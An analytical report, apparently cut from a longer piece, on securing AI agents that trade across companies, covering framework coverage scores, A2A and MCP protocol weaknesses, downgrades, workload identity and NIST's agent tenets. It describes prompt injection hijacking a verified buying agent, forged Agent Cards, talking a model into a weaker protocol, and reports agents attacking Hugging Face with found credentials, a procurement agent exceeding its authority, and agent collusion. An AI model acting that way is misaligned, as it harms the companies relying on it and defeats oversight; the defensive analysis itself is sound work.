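They then rated all 16 frameworks on every item, producing 3,088 scores. They scored NIST's framework together with a separate NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI, and treated OWASP's agentic work as a suite of five documents, so neither result is a score for the best-known document alone. ISO/IEC 42001 and the ETSI standard were not among the 16.

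OWASP had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, or about 126 of the 193 threats. However, it offered direct and specific mitigation for only 28 threats (14.5%). It gave moderate, indirect help with the other 98 covered threats and minimal guidance on the remaining 67. The table gives the same breakdown for seven of the frameworks, with the percentages converted to counts.

| Framework | Threats covered (score 2 or 3) | Threats with direct mitigation (score 3) |
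|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic documents | 126 | 28 |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 120 | 9 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon engineers | 120 | 6 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 | 19 |
| Framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 98 | 2 |
| NIST's framework with its attack taxonomy | 94 | 10 |
| Cisco's scanner for the A2A protocol | 28 | 1 |

The leading frameworks cover similar numbers of threats (second column) but differ more in how many they offer direct mitigations for (third column). The Defense Department's toolkit covers only six fewer threats than OWASP but has a third as many direct mitigations. ATLAS covers fewer threats than the toolkit but offers direct mitigations for twice as many.

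Non-determinism had the weakest coverage, with a mean score of 1.231 across all the frameworks. Non-determinism means that an agent can respond differently to the same input, so it may pass a test once and fail it later. Data leakage had the next lowest score at 1.340, followed by trust exploitation at 1.369.

These means make coverage look better than it is, because the lowest possible score is 1. Each score of 2 adds one point above that minimum and each score of 3 adds two, so a mean of 1.231 for non-determinism implies that at most 23.1% of its scores were 2 or higher. For data leakage, the limit is 34%. Data leakage and trust exploitation probably matter most to a manufacturer whose order passes through two other companies, and both are among the three weakest categories.

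### A claim in the abstract that doesn't fit the scores

Nguyen and colleagues state in their abstract that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". This can't be true under their definition of coverage. If OWASP covered no more than half of the threats in each category, it would cover no more than half of the whole list, but they report that it covers 65.3%.

The category scores lead to the same conclusion. OWASP averages 2.16 across the 19 identity and provenance threats, or 41 points in total. Nineteen scores of 2 would give 38, so OWASP must have three more 3s than 1s. It can therefore have at most eight 1s, which means it covers at least 11 of the 19 threats.

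The abstract probably garbles a different finding. In a chart caption, the authors write that no category's mean score across all 16 frameworks reaches 1.6, the level at which they think a majority of frameworks offer meaningful coverage. Memory poisoning comes closest, at 1.578. The authors don't explain how they chose 1.6. If no framework had scored a 3 on memory poisoning, a mean of 1.578 would require 57.8% of the scores to be 2s, which is already a majority.

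The abstract's claim might hold if "coverage" meant only direct mitigation, but the paper doesn't use the word that way. People who cite the study should replace the claim with a simpler result: even the best framework gives direct and specific help with only about one threat in seven.

### How far to trust the scores

An AI model proposed the threats, and the first round of expert review had one reviewer, a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI. In their abstract, Nguyen and colleagues describe this as validation by "domain experts". Their disclaimer describes the threats as plausible but not necessarily confirmed in any product. They were still reviewing the literature on each threat when they published.

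The list is probably unfair to NIST. The prompts made the model explain how each threat differed from the known risks of single AI systems, so that it wouldn't repeat what NIST's publications already address. This is a sensible way to find new threats, but it makes the list a poor measure of NIST's coverage because it excludes many of the threats that NIST would have covered.

Weighting every item equally distorts the results further. Injection has seven items, so a framework that dealt perfectly with injection and nothing else would score 3.6%. Non-determinism and data leakage together have 68 items, more than a third of the total. Every framework got the minimum score on five items. Two of these concern randomness in particular planning algorithms, and another is a catch-all for "other" trust risks, which no framework could address directly because it doesn't name a threat. Cisco's scanner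 covers only 28 threats because it deals solely with A2A, but for a manufacturer whose agent orders over A2A, it may be more useful than frameworks that cover four times as many.

The method section explains how the threats were produced, but not who assigned the 3,088 scores or whether a second person would have agreed with them. The line between "minimal guidance" and "moderate, indirect coverage" is blurry, and 98 of OWASP's 126 covered threats received the score just above it. A slightly stricter scorer could arrive at a coverage figure well below 65.3% without making any obvious mistake. The count of 28 direct mitigations is likely to be more stable, since it's easier to agree on whether a document contains a specific countermeasure.

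Finally, the paper is a response to a NIST request for information. People who answer such requests often want the agency to do more, which gives them a reason to emphasise gaps. Nothing in the paper suggests that this changed the scores, but it's still a reason for someone else to repeat the exercise, preferably with a shorter list of threats that have caused real losses.

### Are general frameworks supposed to cover this?

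A defender of these frameworks could argue that the comparison is unfair because the organisations behind them all expect somebody to add specific controls later. NIST made its framework "use-case agnostic" so that a hospital and a steel mill could both use it. ETSI presents its standard as a baseline, and published a separate guide to implementing the earlier specification that the standard was based on. A companion report to ATLAS links the attacks in ATLAS to the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. A low score for direct mitigation may therefore only reflect how general a document was meant to be.

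deVadoss argues along similar lines that companies should begin with the design of each agent, including what it may do, which tools it may use and when a person must approve, and should use governance to enforce that design. When independently owned agents work together, the companies still have to define identity, trust, contracts, data sharing and escalation for themselves. In deVadoss's evaluation on 10,000 business tasks, agents with heavy controls but poor design succeeded safely 50.8% of the time, against 70.6% for the architecture that deVadoss proposes. An author's own design usually wins the author's own test, so the size of the gap means little. The direction is plausible, since a control can't enforce a limit that nobody has set.

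The frameworks' defender is right about their purpose. Adding a chapter on purchase orders to NIST's framework would be the wrong way to fix the problem, and a company shouldn't reject ETSI's standard because it doesn't mention carriers.

But the defence assumes that somebody will fill in the details, and that it doesn't matter much if each company does so separately. That assumption is fine within one company but not between companies. Suppose the manufacturer's policy is that a buying agent's authority ends as soon as the manufacturer sends a cancellation notice, while the supplier's policy is to check for notices every night. Both policies are reasonable ways to complete a general framework, and an assessor might approve both. But if the manufacturer cancels the agent's authority at ten in the morning and the agent orders 400 housings at noon, the supplier will start cutting metal for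 an order that the manufacturer believes doesn't exist.

Both companies need the same details in writing before the order is placed. NIST's planned overlay for multi-agent systems could eventually supply some of them, as could industry control sets such as AIUC-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. Until the companies adopt a common text, each can follow all its chosen frameworks and still be wrong about what the other will do.

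## Checking what the agent protocols enforce

The manufacturer and the supplier can follow different security frameworks, but their agents have to use the same protocol to exchange an order. A protocol could specify some of the details that each company now fills in separately. A2A is the main candidate for the pump-housing order. Google launched it in 2025, and version 1.0 followed in 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

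A2A 1.0 has reasonable rules for a connection between two agents. It has very few for an order that passes through three companies.

### The pump-housing order over A2A

The table sorts the main security rules in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* by the step of the order to which they apply.

| Step | Required | Recommended | Left to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the Agent Card | An encrypted connection | Check the server's certificate, and the card's signature if it has one | Whether to sign the card, and whose signing keys to trust |
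| Logging in | Authenticate every request | Replace credentials regularly and have a way to revoke them | How the buyer gets credentials, and what each buyer may do |
| Sending the order | Check permissions on every request and validate the input | Limit the size and number of requests | Whether to detect duplicate orders |
| Receiving the result | Show a task only to clients with access to it | Log security events and keep an audit trail | Which messages to keep |

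The buying agent's software starts with the supplier's Agent Card. The card must give the agent's name and skills, but the fields for the company behind the agent, the login requirements and the card's signature are optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* says clients should verify a signature when there is one, so the manufacturer can follow every rule and still act on an unsigned card. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building framework, explains that someone who alters a card can send the buying agent to a different server or remove the login requirement.

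A signature lets the manufacturer detect such changes, but it doesn't prove whose agent this is, since a fraudster can sign a card too. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to deal with the organisation that holds the key.

Next, the buying agent logs in. The supplier can accept anything from an API key, which works much like a password, to mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. Servers must reject requests that lack credentials, but they authenticate requests according to the requirements they declare, and the field for declaring them is optional. A supplier whose server requires no credentials could therefore argue to an assessor that it conforms.

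It's hard to tell how many agent servers have no login. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 30,000 copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, that were exposed to the internet. Exposed servers may still require a password, so the number with no login could be much smaller.

Then the buying agent asks for 400 housings by the 14th. Suppose the connection drops before the supplier replies, and the agent sends its message again. Every A2A message has an identifier that the supplier can use to spot duplicates, but the supplier doesn't have to use it, so the manufacturer might get 800 housings.

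A2A has a feature that could have stopped the carrier's agent from booking a crane. An agent that needs a credential or a person's approval can pause its task and ask. If the carrier's agent pauses, the supplier's agent can pause too and pass the request back to the manufacturer, where someone can refuse to pay for a crane. But the carrier's agent first has to recognise that it needs approval. The current draft of A2A, quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), also doesn't define the scope, validity or revocation of an approval, so one approval could cover a single crane or every crane this year.

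The sales agent returns its confirmation as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. Neither messages nor artifacts have a signature field, so if the companies later disagree about what the buying agent ordered, each has only its own logs as evidence. The A2A specification also warns developers not to rely on messages for critical information, because an agent that disconnects may miss some of them. If the manufacturer changes its mind, it can ask the supplier's server to cancel the task. The server has to try, but A2A doesn't guarantee success.

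Developers can check some of this automatically. Ghumare describes the testing kit that A2A's maintainers run against their own software as the closest thing to a conformance suite. But A2A lets each company define its own permissions, so such a kit has no common rule to check them against.

### MCP, ACP and ANP

Zou and colleagues point out that MCP's core specification has no agent identities and no way for two agents to authenticate each other. This matters less when the sales agent looks up stock through MCP, because both ends of the connection belong to the supplier. The omissions become more serious if the supplier lets customers' agents connect to its MCP server directly.

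*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes MCP's July 2026 revision as its biggest since launch. The revision changed how MCP handles authorisation. One proposal for handling long-running tasks would have required servers to check, on every request about a task, that the client had permission to access it. Mindgard, an AI security company, found that the sentence requiring this check was missing from the specification published on 28 July. Without it, an assessor has a weaker basis for failing a server that shows one customer another customer's task.

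IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) also connects agents to each other, using ordinary web requests. *A2A Protocol Tech Update* (2026) lists ACP's integration into A2A among the changes as of March. The two protocols are converging, so a new control set can probably concentrate on A2A.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a name whose owner can prove control of it with a cryptographic key, without a central registry. From this alone, the supplier could tell that the same key holder had come back, but would still need a way to connect that key holder to the manufacturer. Zou and colleagues note that ANP's white paper covers access control and accountability less thoroughly than identity and discovery.

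### Weaknesses in A2A's own rules

A company could close some of A2A's gaps by following every recommendation and turning on every optional safeguard. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) looked for weaknesses that would remain even if everyone did this.

They used AI models to break the text of A2A 1.0.0 into 929 statements and then build a map of 37 states an exchange can be in and 76 ways of moving between them. They then had a model search the map for harmful sequences that no rule forbids. Five runs produced 17 candidates. After automated checks and a manual review, they confirmed 11, which the table groups by kind.

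| Kind of weakness | Number | What it could mean for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that nobody has to verify | 2 | The sales agent advertises skills that it doesn't have |
| Conversations without an owner | 1 | Another customer's agent gets answers based on the manufacturer's negotiations |
| Identity or authority that blurs along a chain | 2 | The manufacturer can't tell whether the supplier or the carrier wants a credential |
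| Poor protection for work in progress | 4 | An agent keeps receiving updates after the supplier withdraws its access |
| Tasks that can hang forever | 2 | Two agents each wait for the other to act |

Of these, Lotfi and colleagues consider the conversations without an owner and the loss of identity along a chain the most severe. The loss of identity follows directly from A2A's design. Each agent can identify only the agent that contacted it, so when a request for a credential travels back from the carrier through the supplier, nothing in it identifies the agent that needs the credential. A dishonest agent in the middle could keep the credential and reuse it.

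The weakness involving conversations is more debatable. A2A lets an agent group related tasks under a context identifier, so the sales agent can remember last week's negotiation. Lotfi and colleagues argue that A2A's access rules cover tasks but not contexts. However, the A2A specification applies those rules to operations that access "tasks and other resources", and a developer could reasonably treat a context as a resource. An attacker would also have to learn the identifier, which is difficult if it is long and random. The maintainers should still clarify the rule, because an assessor can't confidently fail a company for breaking a rule that careful readers interpret differently.

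There is fairly good evidence that the protocols' written rules have these weaknesses. For three of the findings, including the two most severe, Lotfi and colleagues built formal models in which the problem appears under the current rules and disappears with their proposed fix. They didn't attack any working agents, and companies may well have added their own protections, so the study can't show how often real deployments are vulnerable.

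The study also doesn't show that A2A has only 11 weaknesses. The researchers report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines the share of reported weaknesses that were real (11 of 15, once they removed a duplicate) with the share of real weaknesses that the method found. The score is 84.6% only if the second share is 100%. But nobody has a complete list of A2A's weaknesses, so the score leaves out any that the method missed.

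It's unclear how many of the 11 the maintainers have fixed. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two most severe, and A2A's steering committee was still working with them on changes when they wrote the paper. Another of the 11 concerns approvals being used beyond their original purpose. By August, according to Ghumare, the specification barred agents from treating a pause for approval as permission in itself, or from assuming that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages. These rules solve only part of the problem, because the draft that AGNTCY quotes still leaves the scope of an approval undefined.

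### Weaknesses in running systems

In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested two running systems for 14 kinds of vulnerability. The systems were the official version of CORAL, a protocol that includes blockchain payments, and an implementation of ACP built with ACP's software kit.

CORAL had a sound design but serious faults in its code. The gateway that handles live connections did not properly authenticate agents or enforce their permissions. CORAL's developers could fix that without changing the protocol. ACP's problems came from its specification, which makes message signatures optional, so every developer who follows it has to remember to require them. In the tests, setups that didn't enforce signatures were open to altered messages and stolen data.

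The researchers recommend combining CORAL's design with ACP's message signatures and making the signatures mandatory. A2A hasn't adopted that idea, since version 1.0 has signatures for Agent Cards but not for the orders that follow.

This study isn't a sound basis for ranking A2A against the other two, because Louck and colleagues assessed A2A only from published literature. They say it protects messages with cryptographic signatures, but the 1.0 message format has no field for a signature.

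### Protocol downgrade

When two agents support several versions of a protocol, they need a way to choose one. A downgrade happens when they choose a weaker option than they could have used, either by accident or because an attacker caused it.

A2A clients can easily downgrade to an older version of the protocol by accident. The Agentic AI Foundation warns developers that if a client doesn't state its version, the server defaults to 0.3. Version 0.3 introduced signatures on Agent Cards, but only 1.0 specified exactly how to create and check them. Suppliers can't simply switch off 0.3, because some customers may still need it. For example, Corti's *A2A Protocol* page states that the company's current service implements 0.3, not 1.0.

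Agents can also ignore optional features. Suppose the manufacturer wants an A2A extension to add a tamper-evident record to each order. If the supplier's agent doesn't support the requested version, the A2A specification recommends that it ignore the extension and carry on, unless the supplier's own card marks the extension as required. The manufacturer has to check the card for that version and refuse to order if it isn't supported.

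AI agents could make downgrades worse, because a language model might accept a weaker option if told that the secure server is down for maintenance. The software around the model should therefore decide which options are acceptable. This matters for ANP, which has a layer for negotiating which protocol to use.

The draft *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Sarker, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents must authenticate, encrypt and authorise every interaction, with no weaker mode to fall back on. Both sides must authenticate before they exchange any information about the task. They can still negotiate other features, such as video. An attacker who interferes with that negotiation might make the connection less useful, but couldn't turn off authentication.

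The drawback is that a manufacturer with a strict security minimum can't order from a supplier whose software doesn't meet it. For a $200 order of bolts, the manufacturer may prefer to take the risk. For agents that can spend large sums or send trucks to a factory, a failed order is usually better than an insecure one.

The draft by Sarker and colleagues is an early individual submission to the IETF and is not binding. But a control set could impose a similar minimum on top of A2A today. It would need to list the accepted versions and login methods, and require each company's software to refuse anything else.

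### Do voting and dissent belong in a protocol?

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, want groups of agents to be able to make decisions together, which takes much more than secure connections. They looked in agent protocols for six functions that this would require: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit record that lets someone reconstruct the decision.

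A June 2026 comparison covered MCP, A2A, ACP, ANP and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. Each protocol could score two points per function for full support or one for partial support, up to a total of 12. ACP and ERC-8004 scored 2, MCP and A2A scored 1, and ANP scored 0. No protocol fully supported any function, and none even partially supported voting, dissent or human escalation.

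Some of these scores are doubtful. Kang and Diponegoro give A2A no points for human escalation, but A2A's pause for approval can carry a request back through a chain of agents to a person. That looks like partial support by their own definition. They also give ACP a point for negotiation messages such as "propose" and "counter", but both Louck et al. and Sarker et al. describe ACP as a protocol for ordinary web requests. These descriptions may refer to different protocols.

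They argue for standard voting messages because, without them, every developer has to invent their own. In their main example, a company asks five agents to decide whether a proposed system meets its compliance rules. A2A can carry the agents' votes, but it has no shared rules for counting them or for recording that the security reviewer objected. With a standard format, agents from different vendors could take part and an auditor could read the result.

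Voting may be useful inside a company, but it doesn't suit an order for pump housings. The manufacturer decides what to order, the supplier decides whether to accept, and neither wants to be outvoted by the other two companies. A vote also means little unless somebody controls who can join, because a company could add ten more agents and win. Even honest agents may all make the same mistake if they run on copies of the same model.

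Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment in which governance rules reduced collusion between agents from 50% to 5.6%. The result is a reason to take rules for groups of agents seriously, but it doesn't show that the rules have to be part of a communication protocol.

Voting and deliberation therefore belong in optional extensions, for the groups that want them. But the pump-housing order does need some form of membership, escalation and audit. The supplier has to know which agents may order for the manufacturer, a person has to be able to refuse the crane, and an investigator has to be able to reconstruct what happened. Dissent only needs to be recorded. If the carrier's agent warned that the delivery date was impossible and the sales agent booked it anyway, the investigator should be able to find the warning.

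### The case for a small protocol

A2A's designers left out much of this on purpose. The A2A specification treats agents as standard enterprise applications and reuses existing web technology for encryption and logins. A supplier can connect a sales agent to its existing login system, which its security team already knows how to run. New security mechanisms would take years to test and would probably have flaws. In the programme for AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), two A2A maintainers describe version 1.0 as a deliberate choice of "maturity over reinvention".

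The designers also want agents to work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools. A supplier has good commercial reasons not to show customers how its sales agent sets prices. Companies also organise permissions differently, and one may assign them by job title while another assigns them by project. If A2A imposed one permission system, many companies would ignore it or choose another protocol.

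This is a good argument for leaving out anything that one company can decide alone. The manufacturer doesn't care whether the supplier's permissions depend on job titles, as long as strangers can't read its orders. The argument is weaker for information that has to be passed along a whole chain of requests. Lotfi and colleagues want A2A to define how an agent shows who started the chain, because the protection fails if one participant doesn't enforce it.

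A control set could turn many of A2A's recommendations into requirements without changing the protocol. It could require signed cards and certificate checks, and require suppliers to reject duplicate orders. It could make the carrier verify that the manufacturer approved the crane only if the companies also agreed on where that approval goes in a message and how to check it. A2A's extensions could carry a delegation token for this purpose if all three companies use the same kind and refuse to proceed without it.

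## Specifying how an agent proves its identity to another organisation

A2A lets the supplier accept weak proof of the buying agent's identity, so a control set has to be stricter. Most proposals start from workload identity, a cryptographic identity issued to a running program rather than a person. It works well between companies that have already exchanged keys, but much less well between companies that haven't.

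### How the supplier checks the buying agent

SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed system for workload identity. It gives each program a name of the form `spiffe://trust-domain/path`, so the buying agent might be named `spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/buying-agent`. Here `manufacturer.example` identifies the manufacturer's trust domain, and the manufacturer chooses the path. WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, is writing more general specifications in which a SPIFFE name is one kind of identifier.

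Anyone can copy a name, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the name to a cryptographic key. Kasselman and colleagues describe the main pieces of the process. For the pump-housing order, it would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer starts the buying agent, and the manufacturer's issuing service checks the program. It might check which machine the program runs on and whether anyone has altered the software.
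2. If the program passes, the service signs a credential containing the agent's name, a public key and an expiry time. The agent's software keeps the matching private key.
3. The agent's software contacts the supplier and presents the credential.
4. The supplier's software checks the signature on the credential with the public keys in the manufacturer's trust anchor. It also checks the expiry time and the trust domain.
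5. The agent's software signs something new with its private key, and the supplier's software checks that signature with the public key in the credential. A thief who copied only the credential would fail here.
6. The supplier's software decides what this agent may do.

The agent's software automatically fetches a new credential before the old one expires. The language model takes no part in this. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to credentials because a planted instruction could trick it into revealing them.

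An agent can prove its identity while it sets up an encrypted connection, using mutual TLS. But many companies have a gateway or load balancer that ends the connection and opens a new one behind it, so the sales agent may never see the buying agent's certificate. In WIMSE's alternative, the agent's software signs each request. In one version, the signature covers the request's content, so changing 400 housings to 4,000 along the way would invalidate it. Such signatures could partly make up for the lack of signed orders in A2A, as long as the supplier keeps the whole signed request and the keys needed to check it later.

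Anyone who obtains a copy of an API key or one type of SPIFFE credential can use it, because neither requires proof of a private key. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found working credentials for its systems and shared access information with each other, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. If a control set required proof of a private key with every order, a copied credential would be useless without the key.

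### What the companies have to exchange first

The supplier can get the manufacturer's trust anchor through federation, SPIFFE's procedure for sharing trust anchors. Each company publishes its current public keys at a web address, and the other company's software fetches them regularly in case they change. Someone at the supplier first has to enter the manufacturer's trust domain and the address of its keys. The supplier's software must accept those keys only for names in the manufacturer's domain, or the manufacturer could issue an identity in the carrier's name.

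The manufacturer's keys verify the credentials of both its buying agent and the program that books its meeting rooms, so the supplier also needs to know which names may place orders. It should ask what the manufacturer checks before issuing a credential, because a credential proves very little if the company gives one to any program that requests it.

None of this is especially hard for companies with a standing contract, whose staff can confirm a web address by phone, but it becomes tedious as the number of partners grows. If 100 companies all traded with each other, they would need 4,950 separate arrangements.

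It's much harder if the sales agent picks a carrier it found on the open internet. The supplier's software can fetch keys from the carrier's website, and an ordinary web certificate will show that the keys came from that domain. But a fraudster can register a plausible domain, publish keys there and issue a credential to an agent. Every check would succeed because the agent does belong to whoever controls the domain, but the supplier still wouldn't know whether that person owns any trucks.

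Even organisations under one government haven't settled how to establish an AI agent's identity. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no unified system for doing so, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### How much can existing standards do?

The leading IETF proposal began as a January draft by Kasselman and Lombardo (2026), *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization*. By July it had six authors and a broader title. The WIMSE group has since adopted it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's term for everything a company needs to manage its agents' identities and permissions.

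They mainly argue that companies can largely reuse existing standards, and they worry that developers who don't know about those standards are inventing incompatible replacements. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said this autumn that the community was divided between adapting existing standards and starting afresh, but that more people favoured adapting them (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*).

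The claim is mostly right about how to name a program, issue it a credential and prove possession of a key. "Existing" is a little generous, since the claim also relies on specifications that are still being written. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for logging in, likewise warned NIST that agents require detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

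A bigger problem for a control set is that the draft leaves so much for each company to decide. The table gives examples of how a control set could tighten the draft.

| Subject | What the draft requires | A stricter control | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Exactly one identifier per agent | Never reuse a retired name | Ask the issuing service to give a new agent an old name |
| Lifetime | An expiry time, preferably soon | Expiry within an hour | Present a credential 61 minutes after its issue |
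| Proof of the private key | No single method | Proof with every order | Copy a credential to another machine and try to order |
| Checks before issue | No particular check | A minimum list that both companies have seen | Alter the agent's software and request a credential |

The reuse claim is weakest for access between companies, which is what the pump-housing order most needs. When an agent needs access to another company's systems, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that it exchange its current token for a grant that the other company's authorisation server will accept. That server must already trust the issuer of the grant. One variant relies on an identity provider that all the servers trust, which Kasselman and colleagues describe as typical within an enterprise. The manufacturer and the carrier probably share no such provider.

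There's also some confusion about what an identifier identifies. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at the IETF's November meeting discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. Suppose the manufacturer runs fifty copies of its buying agent and an attacker hijacks one. If all fifty share a name, the supplier can't use the name to block only the hijacked copy. If each has its own name, the supplier can't list them all in advance, and needs a rule such as "accept any name that begins with this path". Either approach can work, but both companies have to use the same one.

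### Gateways and outside vouchers

In their March draft, *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) began with the problem of dealings between companies. Under the draft, one company would not assume that another's credentials were valid until the two had explicitly established trust. Each trust domain must define its trust anchors, how it issues and revokes credentials, which credentials it accepts, and what it records.

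The draft also gives each company an agent gateway, which handles its agents' dealings with outsiders. The supplier's gateway would authenticate the manufacturer's gateway, check the chain of delegation, apply the supplier's policy and keep a record. This gives the security team one place to enforce its rules. It could also let the manufacturer reorganise its internal agents without telling every supplier.

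Gateways also have risks. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, discussed a proxy that, much like a gateway, attaches credentials to an agent's requests. A proxy that does this for any request is itself a confused deputy, and if all the agents behind it share one credential, nobody can tell them apart in the logs. A control set that allows gateways should therefore require them to pass on each agent's identity.

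The draft by King and colleagues raises better questions about cross-company trust than the WIMSE draft does, but it gives few specific answers because each company can still set its own rules. It also deliberately leaves naming and discovery unstandardised, so two parties with no prior contact would need another way to find each other's keys. The draft was due to expire in September.

Verifiable credentials are a more promising approach for organisations that have never dealt with each other. A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to others, who check the signature themselves. Suppose a national business register issued the carrier a credential containing its legal name, registration number and public key. The carrier could use the matching private key to sign a statement that the booking agent acts on its behalf. A supplier that trusted the register could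 then check both statements, and would need only the register's keys in advance rather than those of thousands of carriers.

SpruceID told NIST in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that identity systems, including software for verifiable credentials, can be adapted for agents. SpruceID builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In *Re*, astral100 (2026) urged NIST to add decentralised identifiers, which ANP also uses, for open networks alongside the enterprise standards. GoDaddy favours an agent naming service based on domain names, which it sells, according to a summary of comments by the Technology Policy Institute (2026).

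Of these, only the credential from a register would tell the supplier which legal entity it's dealing with. But somebody has to run the register, check applicants and correct mistakes. A dishonest carrier can also still register a company. Registers would work best combined with workload identity, where the company's credential could last for years while each agent's expired within the hour.

### NIST's ten tenets

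NIST began work on agent identity in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre. The paper was mainly a list of questions, such as how agents differ from other software, what information should accompany an agent's identity and how existing standards might need to change. It drew around 650 responses, according to Galluzzo, most of them with dozens of pages of attachments.

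*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles based partly on those responses. Booth wrote it with two colleagues at NIST and one at MITRE. The table groups the ten principles, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and applies them to the order.

| What the tenets call for | In the pump-housing order |
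|---|---|
| An accountable identity for each agent, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it | The buying agent logs in as itself, not as the purchasing manager |
| Delegation | The order shows that the agent is acting for the manufacturer |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | The agent can order parts up to its limit while the job lasts |
| Deterministic access decisions, with permissions kept separate from what the agent decides to try | Ordinary software rejects an order over the limit, whatever the model's reasons |
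| Human involvement when the stakes rise | A person approves the crane |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | The agent can't delete its mistaken order for 4,000 housings |

The tenets are meant to work together. To stop a confused deputy, for instance, a company needs delegation, minimal access, separate permissions and deterministic decisions. In the example of the rival's prices, the supplier's database would have to check which customer asked and refuse the request on that basis.

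NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and says its project is meant to close that gap. It plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. The guide should be useful to engineers, but it won't be a set of requirements. NIST now invites comments on a rolling basis on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page.

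The original scope is a more serious limitation. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the project in the concept paper did not aim to identify and manage external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. That scope could cover a supplier under contract, but not a carrier that an agent found online. It's a defensible place to start because many companies still handle their own agents badly. NIST argued in an August post that many of the current problems, such as people sharing too many of their own credentials with agents, have troubled identity systems for decades.

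### A verified agent can still be manipulated

An agent can pass a correct identity check while following an attacker's instructions. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a document that the manufacturer's buying agent reads, and the agent orders 4,000 housings for delivery to a warehouse the supplier has never heard of. The supplier's identity check will succeed because the name, credential and key all belong to the manufacturer's agent. The signature may even leave the manufacturer worse off, since it can no longer deny that its agent placed the order.

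Thakker makes the same point about credentials inside a company. Short expiry times limit how long a stolen credential stays useful, and a proxy can keep the credential away from the agent, but neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. King and colleagues put runtime safety and content filtering outside the scope of their draft.

An agent can also change while its identity stays the same. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, uses the term "identity drift" for cases where an agent's capabilities evolve but the trust placed in it doesn't. The manufacturer might replace the buying agent's model overnight with one that negotiates harder and is easier to fool. The agent would keep its name because permissions and audit records depend on a stable name. The issuing service could detect the change if it checked the agent's software, and a control set could require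 the manufacturer to retest the agent before it receives any more credentials. The supplier wouldn't need to know which model the agent used.

Proof of identity is still worthwhile because without it, the supplier can't apply a spending limit to the right agent, or block that agent without blocking every other customer. But it has to be combined with checks on what the agent does. The Technology Policy Institute found that several companies and groups, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, told NIST that those checks need at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model.

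### Who answers for the agent?

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical but plausible case in which a team hurriedly launches a procurement agent using an existing software account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The logs are disorganised, and the agent has no named sponsor at the company.

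Workload identity wouldn't fix this by itself. A credential can prove that the order came from `manufacturer.example/purchasing/buying-agent` at 10:14, but it doesn't identify the person responsible for supervising the agent. It may also expire within hours, but a dispute over faulty housings could start six months later. Agents can exist for seconds, and companies can copy them in large numbers. Kantara's list of risks includes orphaned identities, which remain after a company retires an agent, and dormant credentials that attackers can exploit.

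King and colleagues want to bind each agent to an accountable owner or operator, while under NIST's tenets it should be traceable to whoever launched it. But the launcher may be a contractor who has since left, or another agent. An owner has to be someone who still has the authority to switch the agent off and the duty to answer for what it did. The trust domain's name is not a reliable substitute for an owner, because companies merge and let domain names lapse, and someone else can then buy the name.

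Flanagan considers liability perhaps the strongest reason to identify agents, but worries that identifying them could let different services piece together what a person is doing. A service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who gave it. The supplier doesn't need the name of the manufacturer's purchasing manager on every order, and the manager may not want a dozen suppliers to have it.

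A control set could therefore split this duty. The supplier would receive the manufacturer's legal name and registration number, tied to its trust domain. The manufacturer would keep a dated record of the person responsible for each agent. When that person left, the manufacturer would have to appoint a successor or disable the agent. An assessor could test this by picking an order from six months ago and asking the manufacturer who was responsible for the agent that day and who is now.

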